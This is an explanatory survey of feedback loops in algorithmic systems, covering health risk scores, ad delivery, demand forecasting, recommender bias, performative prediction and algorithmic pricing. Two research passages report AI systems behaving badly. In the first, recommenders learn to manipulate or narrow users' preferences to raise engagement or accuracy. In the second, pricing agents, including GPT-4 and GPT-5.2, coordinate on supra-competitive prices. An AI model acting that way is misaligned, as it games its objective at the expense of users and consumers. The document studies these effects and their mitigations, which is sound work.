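The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a calibration check on costs would have shown no problem. A more accurate cost model would still have ranked Black patients too low. The researchers found the problem only because they compared the scores with the patients' illnesses, which the software was not designed to predict.

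The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, although the software still ranked patients by statistical prediction. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original result came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The exact percentages may therefore not apply elsewhere.

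Researchers have since looked for ways to detect such targets earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that compares possible targets, including total costs and chronic conditions, using records from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine which patient information a risk score should include. Adding information can make a score worse when its target is wrong. For example, distance from a hospital might help a model predict low costs for people who are ill but struggle to get treatment.

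### Ads that reach one group without anyone asking

Advertising platforms choose between competing ads partly by predicting who will respond. An employer may want to reach everyone who could do a job, but if it chooses clicks as the campaign's goal, the platform looks for the people most likely to click. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure how this affects who sees an ad. They gave the ads in each comparison the same target audience, budget and running time.

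Their most extreme results came from job ads. An ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female audience, and ads for taxi drivers reached a 75% Black audience. Housing ads also reached different racial groups in different proportions. The researchers had not asked Facebook to favour any group.

The picture in an ad made a large difference to who saw it. To test whether viewers' reactions caused this, Ali and colleagues made some pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. When they aimed these ads at all US users, the audience for stereotypically masculine pictures was still about 60% male, compared with about 45% for stereotypically feminine ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

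The audience also changed when the researchers ran the same ad on different budgets, from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at high ones. This is consistent with other advertisers bidding more to reach women, so that a low-budget ad loses more of those auctions. But the job ads all ran against the same competition, so other advertisers' bids can't explain the differences between them.

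These results describe particular ads and don't show how skewed job and housing ads are in general. By 2019, Facebook had agreed in a lawsuit settlement to stop advertisers from selecting audiences by age or gender for housing, employment and credit ads. That didn't address the skew Ali and colleagues found, because the skew arose after the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system to reduce this kind of skew in the delivery of housing ads.

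### How well other targets work

**Survey-trained models.** Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means that posts predicted to score 2 standard deviations above average would actually score only about 0.4 standard deviations above it. Predicted survey answers are also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies again when a system selects very hard on them.

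A company can also choose a survey question to get the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If they are right, the question may still be useful, but the answers aren't independent evidence that users wanted those posts ranked lower.

In 2022, Facebook trained a model on negative signals, such as closing a post, and used its predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8% to 10% less common. These results are encouraging, given how rarely people take these actions. But groups of users can try to suppress posts they oppose by reporting or blocking them, so platforms cap the effect of these signals or give less weight to accounts that misuse them.

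Another option is to reduce the influence of the most extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that ranked constructive discussion higher, and very frequent posters and probably toxic posts lower. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. People saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform. Milli and colleagues cite a similar result from Twitter, where ranking hostile political posts lower did not reduce likes and shares.

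**Long-term value.** A platform can also try to choose the weights that make people most likely to keep using it, but short tests of this can mislead. Facebook removed many quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active overall. Few companies can run many tests that long, and past data can't easily replace them, because commenters often differ from other users in ways that the records don't show. Even a long test shows only that people came back, which they may do out of habit.

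User controls such as buttons and settings let people say directly what they want, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use them for anything beyond choosing whom to follow. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and prompting people to use them.

Default settings often influence what people end up using more than their own preferences do. Internal Meta research from 2021 found that 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept the counts hidden when that was the default. Neither figure shows how many people prefer hidden counts, since some people in each group may have just kept the setting they were given.

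## When a system's decisions shape the data it learns from

When a system's decisions shape its training data, the system can look more accurate while its decisions get worse, because sales and clicks record only how people responded to what a company stocked or showed them.

### How stockouts pull a forecast down

Suppose weekly demand for a blouse is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units, so mean demand is 100. A shop that starts each week with 100 units sells 80 in a low-demand week. In a high-demand week it sells all 100 and turns away 20 customers, who don't appear in the sales records. Mean recorded sales are therefore 90.

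If the shop forecasts 90 and stocks that amount, it sells 80 or 90, and the new mean is 85. Each round halves the forecast's distance to 80, although demand never changes.

| Stock | Sales in a weak week | Sales in a strong week | Mean recorded sales | Customers turned away in a strong week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 30 |
| 85 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 35 |
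| 82.5 | 80 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 37.5 |

Ordinary accuracy checks make this look like progress. A forecast equal to mean sales misses each week's recorded sales by 10 units in the first row and by only 1.25 in the last.

Ordering at a higher quantile stops the fall but doesn't correct the forecast. With 100 units in stock, the 75% quantile of recorded sales is 100, so a retailer that orders at this level keeps ordering 100, even though the 75% quantile of demand is 120.

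### Correcting for hidden demand

The simplest correction is to leave stockout periods out of the training data. In the VN2 contest, products were out of stock in 10.6% of the weekly records, and Szabłowski treated sales in those weeks as missing. This works when the shelf was empty for a reason unrelated to that week's demand, such as a late delivery. It would be harmful in the blouse example, where every strong week ends in a stockout, because only the weak weeks would remain and the forecast would drop to 80 at once. In the VN2 records, every week marked as out of stock has zero sales, so a week in which a product sold out on Thursday would still count as in stock.

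A company can instead estimate the missing demand from other evidence, as Amazon's researchers did with page views. Such estimates assume that people who look at an unavailable product would have bought it about as often as usual.

Promotions create the opposite problem, because they can raise sales above what a retailer should expect without them. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for both problems, developed at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and retail company. The method treats sales in a stockout as a lower limit on demand and sales in an unplanned promotion as an upper limit on normal demand. Statisticians call data with both kinds of limit doubly censored.

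The method adapts the quantile loss. Suppose a shop sold all 100 of its units, and the model currently gives a 40% chance that demand was higher. For the 90% forecast, 30 of those 40 percentage points lie between 100 and the forecast, and the other 10 lie above it. The method therefore counts the record as three quarters of a case with demand of 100 and one quarter of a case with extremely high demand, which pulls the forecast up. If *t* is the target level and *r* is the model's current probability that demand was no higher than recorded sales, the first share is

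$$w = \frac{t-r}{1-r} = \frac{0.9-0.6}{1-0.6} = 0.75$$

The method treats promotions the opposite way, counting a share of each record as extremely low demand. These shares depend on the model's own forecasts, so training alternates between recalculating them and adjusting the model.

Ye and colleagues proved that this loss leads to the right quantiles if the shares are correct and censoring is independent of demand given the model's other inputs. In practice, the shares may be wrong because they come from a model that is still learning. Censoring may also depend on demand because Meituan's promotions are reactive. If staff start one because a product is selling badly that day, promotions will coincide with weak demand, and the inputs may not fully capture this.

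The method also can't supply information that no record contains. If the blouse shop always stocks 100, it can tell from its data that demand reaches 100 in half of all weeks, but not whether a strong week would bring 120 customers or 200. The shop would have to stock more in some weeks before any weighting could help.

The evidence for the method is mixed. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew true demand, its calibration error was 0.486, compared with 0.492 for a model that discarded censored records. On a new measure that Ye and colleagues designed for censored data, the gap was much larger (0.086 against 0.154). Only the new measure was available for Meituan's real data, in which 23% to 25% of records were censored, so the improvements there may be overstated.

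Meituan also randomly assigned products in several warehouses to the new method or the existing one for seven days. With the same share of products out of stock, the new method reduced overstock by 8%. The company ran the test itself and published no confidence interval.

### Exposure and position bias in recommenders

Recommenders have a more severe version of this problem, called exposure bias. A shop that runs out of blouses still has a record of the ones it sold, but a video that the system never shows gets no clicks at all, so the model may keep ranking it low for lack of evidence.

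Position bias affects items that do appear. Suppose everyone looks at the first item on a page, but only 40% of people look at the fifth. If 10% of the people who look at either item click on it, the first gets 10 clicks per 100 visits and the fifth gets 4. A model trained on the raw clicks would rate the first item two and a half times as good and keep it at the top, where it would continue to get more clicks.

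Engineers can separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position by swapping items between positions at random and measuring how clicks change. They can then divide each item's click rate by the share of people who look at its position. If everyone looks at one position and 40% of people look at another, an item with a 10% click rate in the first and an item with a 4% click rate in the second both have an adjusted rate of 10%.

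**Inverse propensity weighting** corrects click data for differences in how likely the system was to show each item. It divides each click by the probability, or propensity, with which the system showed the item. Suppose a system shows a video to a random 10% of 1,000 people, and 5 of those 100 click. Dividing each click by 0.1 makes it count as ten, which gives an estimate of 50 clicks if all 1,000 people had seen the video.

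The estimate is right on average, but it becomes very noisy when the probability is small. If *c* is the true click rate and *p* the probability of showing the item, the variance of the estimate with *n* people is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{c}{p}-c^2\right)$$

For a video with a true click rate of 5% and 1,000 people, this gives the following standard errors.

| Probability of showing the video | Weight of one click | People who see it, on average | Standard error |
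|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 7.1 percentage points |

In the last row, a single click raises the estimated click rate by 10 percentage points. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent such jumps, but a cap makes the estimates for rarely shown items too low, which is the bias they added the weights to remove.

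### Why systems reserve traffic for exploration

Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being shown. A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring items never shows the others, so its logs contain no evidence about how people would have responded to them. Platforms therefore set aside some traffic for exploration, which means showing items partly to learn about them, as X does when it lifts a little-seen post into the feed. For the weighting to work, the system must also choose items at random and log the probabilities it used.

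Exploration loses some clicks, because an explored item usually replaces one with a higher predicted score. If a platform uses 2% of its slots for exploration, and those slots get a click rate of 3% instead of 5%, the overall rate falls from 5% to 4.96%. That is 0.8% fewer clicks, which is larger than many of the gains that lead platforms to release a new model. The loss appears immediately, while the benefit comes later and is hard to trace to any one item.

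A retailer can explore too. If the blouse shop stocked 130 units in a few randomly chosen weeks, it would soon see sales of 120, but up to 50 blouses could go unsold in a weak week.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions change the outcome itself, rather than just the record of it as stockouts do. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it influences what it was meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as when a model predicts an illness early enough for doctors to prevent it (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026).

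In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Here they depend on the model. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *D(θ)* for the data that appear once the model is in use, the performative risk is the average loss ℓ on that model's own data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced returns the same model. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts it, the data a stable model produces cannot refute that model. Another model might have done better by producing different data, but nobody can tell this from the stable model's logs.

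The blouse shop reaches such a point at 80 units. It forecasts, stocks and sells 80 every week, so the forecast matches sales exactly and retraining doesn't change it. But the shop turns away 40 customers in every strong week.

An invented example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin shows how the two kinds of model differ when predictions affect behaviour. A video app predicts whether people will watch a cookery video. Without the app's influence, 70% of cookery fans and 30% of other people would watch it. But the app places the video higher in the feed when the prediction is high and lower when it is low. This raises or lowers the true chance of watching by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%.

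| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who then watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The first model predicts 70%, but using it raises the true figure to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the true figure to 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%. Let *μ* be the natural distance from 0.5 (here 0.2) and *ε* the strength of the app's influence (also 0.2). The stable prediction is then *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.25 above 0.5, and the optimal prediction is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) ≈ 0.33 above 0.5.

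The optimal model is badly calibrated, since it predicts 83.3% when 76.7% of fans watch. It still has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions make fans more likely to watch and other people less likely to, and behaviour closer to all-or-nothing is easier to predict. "Optimal" therefore means only that the model has the lowest loss, and the app's users might prefer the stable model or neither.

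Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable point when the loss function is smooth and strongly bowl-shaped and the data don't change too sharply when the model does. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. The loss functions of large neural networks don't have this shape, so the proof doesn't cover most recommenders. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case without such conditions in which retraining settles on the model with the highest possible performative risk.

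### Why a system might gain by changing its users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for example by narrowing their interests or driving away people with unusual tastes. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Data also drift for outside reasons, which a later section covers.

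Whether a system takes the second route depends on how engineers train it. Ordinary training scores each prediction by its immediate result, so a recommendation earns no credit for making next month's clicks more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call this possible but unrewarded gain a hidden incentive, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

One experiment used population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers. Predicting one of them badly raised the error now but made the other easy to predict at the next step. Models with ordinary training almost never did this. Models from population-based training often did, especially in large populations, even though the measure of success had not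 changed. Copies that happened to do it scored better later and replaced the others.

They then simulated a news site. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience. Among equally accurate models, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, so weaker models didn't exploit the effect.

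A possible remedy was to move models between copies of the environment so that no model benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

Companies may do something similar to population-based training when they run many A/B tests and keep the versions with the best results over several weeks. Each test can reward effects that the model's own training ignores. Krueger and colleagues did not study this, so the comparison is only a reason to look for such effects.

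### Recommenders that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning can reveal the incentive more directly, because it rewards a recommender for engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase its total reward by showing a user something less appealing today if that makes the user easier to satisfy later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes moved gradually towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so the system could engage them more.

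The researchers measured engagement by users' tastes at the time. They also scored the same choices by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, a rough proxy for how people would have changed without a recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
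| Optimises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises long-term engagement and both other values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement of the three systems, 31% more than the short-term one, so a company that judged them by engagement alone would choose it. But its users ended up choosing things that had almost no value by their original standards. The short-term recommender also changed people's tastes, but less. Adding the two other values to the training target largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unrestricted long-term system.

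A system that keeps people close to their original tastes could hold back changes they would welcome, such as a growing interest in classical music. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large shift in tastes as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of harm.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, so a company using this kind of check would have detected the problem but underestimated it.

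### What simulations leave open

Both studies show that the incentive can exist and that training can lead a system to act on it, but they don't show how often this happens to real people. Krueger and colleagues built the change in users' interests into their news site, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term system would gain from shifting tastes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate people's preferences in practice.

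Evidence from live systems covers parts of the process. An experiment described in a later section found that X's feed can have lasting effects on whom its users follow. To show that a system had learned to cause such effects to raise its score, researchers would also need evidence that its training rewarded them and that its recommendations changed as a result.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

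A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms gives the most detailed evidence of a live feedback loop, although it concerns what the recommender learned rather than an attempt to change users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, gently telling viewers it was time to sleep.

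The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the sleep videos for these users, and removed the bonus once a user had received a sleep video. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treated users received a sleep video, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

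During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. After the bonus ended, overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, then returned to normal. Late-night use stayed 3.6% to 6.9% higher throughout the eight weeks of follow-up.

Because users were assigned at random, the campaign very likely caused the increase. The published margins of error are too small because they treat each day of a user's activity as independent, but the main effects during the campaign are large enough to remain statistically significant after a correction. The effect is still surprisingly large. If it came entirely from people who received a video because of the bonus, their late-night use nearly doubled after a single short clip.

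Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. Before the campaign, the recommender had shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little evidence of whether they liked it. The bonus put such a video in their feeds, their responses entered the training data, and the system then chose videos that suited them better. On this account, this corrected an exposure bias, and the better-matched feed kept people awake.

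The researchers could not observe the recommender's updates, so they looked for signs of them in its recommendations. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games had a 3.9% larger share of treated users' feeds than of the control group's, anime had a 2.5% larger share, and books had a 2.4% smaller share. These are relative changes, so games rose from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most.

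Two results count against the explanation that the clips simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Users became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change.

Other findings fit the explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

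The larger share of games may also have a simpler explanation in the time of day, which the recommender takes into account. The published shares combine day and night, so if the recommender normally shows more games after midnight, people who stay up later will see a larger share of games even if the model has learned nothing new about them. This wouldn't explain why they kept staying up later, but it makes the feed shares weaker evidence of learning.

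A stronger test would run the same campaign for two random groups but exclude one group's responses to the sleep videos from the training data. If late-night use then stayed higher only in the group whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be the likely cause.

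## Automated prices that respond to competitors and to individual customers

A feedback loop can also form between two companies when each one's software reacts to the other's prices. Two booksellers on Amazon Marketplace created such a loop by accident in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen recounts how a researcher in his biology laboratory looked for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found used copies from $35.54 but the two new copies priced at more than $1.7 million each.

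Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The first rule lowered the price by 0.17% and the second raised it by 27%, so together they increased it by almost 27% a day. At that rate, a $135 book would reach $23.7 million in about 51 days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell too, to $134.97.

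Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath probably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered, so it had to charge more to cover the cost. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the same kind of rules would have pushed the price down every day instead. Hard limits on the maximum and minimum price would have stopped the spiral in either direction.

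Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, modelled online retailers that choose pricing rules that react to rivals, and found that even simple rules can raise the prices customers pay without any collusion. A likely reason is that a retailer expects to gain little from a price cut if a rival's software will respond within minutes.

### How algorithms can learn to keep prices high

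Pricing software can learn by trial and error to keep prices high, without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. They simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm maximized its own profit in a single period, both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

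Each firm's algorithm keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. It has a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period, and a column for every price the algorithm could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After each period, the algorithm updates one cell:

$$\text{new} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best value in the next row})$$

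Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ* is the weight on future profits, set to 0.15 and 0.95 in the main experiment. For example, a cell holding 5 rises to 5.093 if the period's profit is 0.30 and the best value in the next row is 5.6. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value.

The researchers measured the result as the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms achieved:

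$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

This share was between 70% and 90% across the learning settings tested. It was 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The algorithms could communicate only through their prices and were not instructed to cooperate.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two algorithms may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Economists usually look for a pattern of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period at the high price. One cuts its price and earns 15 for one period, but its rival responds and both earn 6 for the next five periods. The firm that cut its price gains 5 at first and then loses 20, so it would have earned more by keeping the high price.

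Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms punish a competitor's price cut by forcing one trained algorithm to lower its price for a single period. The other algorithm typically responded by cutting its own price 13%, from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. In about half of the sessions, neither algorithm could have earned more by changing its price.

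### Whether this could happen in a real market

Training took 850,000 periods on average at typical settings, or about eight years for a shop that changed its price every five minutes. During that time, the shop would often charge random prices and lose money. Profits began to rise well before training ended, but the process is still far too slow for most shops. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

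Firms could instead train their software in a simulator, but the coordination may not carry over to a new opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that had trained with different partners, the share of the collusive gain they earned fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the test with learning switched off, and its measure of coordination fell from 0.669 between training partners to 0.134 between algorithms that had not trained together. The algorithms had therefore learned to coordinate with a particular partner and had no general strategy for keeping prices high. In a live market, they would have to learn again at the firms' expense.

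Whether pricing algorithms collude also depends on their design. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning algorithms don't collude if they keep trying random prices often enough, and there is little evidence that companies use Q-learning widely to set prices. Some companies do use software that learns in other ways. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a count in which 27% of the companies selling repricing software to online merchants described their algorithms as self-learning. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reproduced the response to a price cut in 80 simulated runs, but concluded that such algorithms are easy to fool and risky to use without close supervision. A competitor could exploit them, which gives firms a reason to avoid them.

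### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There is no public record of which stations use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, searched public price data for sudden changes in how each station set prices, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

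Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. To account for this, the researchers measured support from a brand's headquarters, which an individual station doesn't control, by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. Two of the researchers summarise the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15%. The effect was much smaller at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just setting better prices.

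| Market | Who adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| Two stations (2020 working paper) | One station | None |
| Two stations (2020 working paper) | Both stations | +28% |
| Two or three stations (later version) | All stations | Almost +40%, compared with markets where none adopted |

The 28% figure comes from an early version of the study by Assad et al. The published version kept the finding that margins rise only if every station in a small market adopts algorithmic pricing. In such markets, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, which resembles the punishment in the simulations, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

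The study can't show that the algorithms learned this independently. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so competitors may have used the same program. The result also may not hold everywhere. In Sweden, the handful of stations that used AI pricing from 2021 to 2023 had somewhat lower margins on average.

### Language models that set prices

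The main objection to Q-learning is that it needs a long training period in the market, which a large language model does not. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, the model received recent prices and its own sales, profits and notes, then wrote new plans and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

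The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. With either prompt, the model could correctly answer whether undercutting raises sales, so the results differed because of what the prompts emphasized, not because one gave the model new information.

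Some of the model's notes mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose again. The model set higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, since a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice.

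They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, again above the competitive price of 1.47 and below the monopoly price of 1.92. On the profit measure used for the Q-learning experiments, the firms achieved about 43% of the possible gain from collusion, about half as much as with Q-learning.

Other models produce weaker effects. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that coordination also weakens when the two firms' agents differ, as they often would in practice.

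Both studies tested instructions telling the models not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this brought prices close to cost, below the competitive level. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits worked better, and adding an active third competitor worked best. A company that relies on a prompt would therefore need to test it with the model it uses, and again after an update.

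### When rivals share the same software

In all of these simulations, each firm's software uses only public prices and its own results. Competitors can coordinate more directly by giving private data to one supplier, whose software then recommends prices to all of them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. The software can use information that competitors would normally keep from each other, so it doesn't have to discover cooperation by trial and error.

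The best-known case concerns RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits against it by 2023, in which tenants claimed the software had let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, arguing that landlords had shared non-public information about rents and leases, and that the software used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

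In November 2025, the US Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement, subject to court approval, in which RealPage admits no liability. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

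These terms deal with shared data, so they wouldn't prevent independent algorithms from learning to keep prices high using public prices alone. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries targets agreements between companies, so a firm that adopts such an algorithm on its own generally doesn't break the law. They suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and look for programs that punish price cuts.

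### Setting a price for one customer

Personalised pricing uses data about a customer to decide what that customer pays. The software predicts the chance that the person will buy at each possible price, then picks the price *p* with the highest expected profit:

$$(p - \text{cost}) \times P(\text{this customer buys at } p)$$

In an invented example, a product costs the shop $4, and the shop is choosing between a price of $8 and one of $10.

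| Customer | Chance of buying at $8 | Chance of buying at $10 | Expected profit at $8 | Expected profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 60% | 50% | $2.40 | **$3.00** |
| Occasional | 50% | 20% | **$2.00** | $1.20 |

The personalised price is $10 for the regular customer and $8 for the occasional one. The shop may present this as a $10 price for everyone and a $2 coupon for the occasional customer, which has the same effect.

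Other practices make prices vary too. With time-based pricing, everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price, as when a hotel charges more on a holiday weekend. Zalando's discounts vary by article and country, but not by shopper. In a random price test, two people can see different prices at the same moment, but who sees which price is random. The results can still help a company personalise prices later, because they show how different groups respond to a price.

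Economists defend personalised pricing by arguing that it can serve people whom a single price would exclude. In the example, whether any customer gains depends on what the single price would have been. With equal numbers of regular and occasional customers, $8 earns $4.40 per pair and $10 earns $4.20, so the single price would be $8. Personalisation would then raise the regular customer's price without lowering the occasional customer's. But if the occasional customer's chance of buying at $8 were 40% instead of 50%, $8 would earn only $4.00 per pair. The single price would then be $10, and personalisation would give the occasional customer a $2 discount without raising the regular customer's price.

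### What investigators have found in shops

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings from a study of companies that supply pricing tools and advice. These companies had worked with at least 250 clients and could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Because the staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential information, the findings show what the tools can do, but not how many shops charge individuals different prices or how large the differences are.

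In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two US non-profit organisations, published the results of a test of real prices on the grocery-delivery service Instacart. In the test, 437 volunteers checked the same items at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average.

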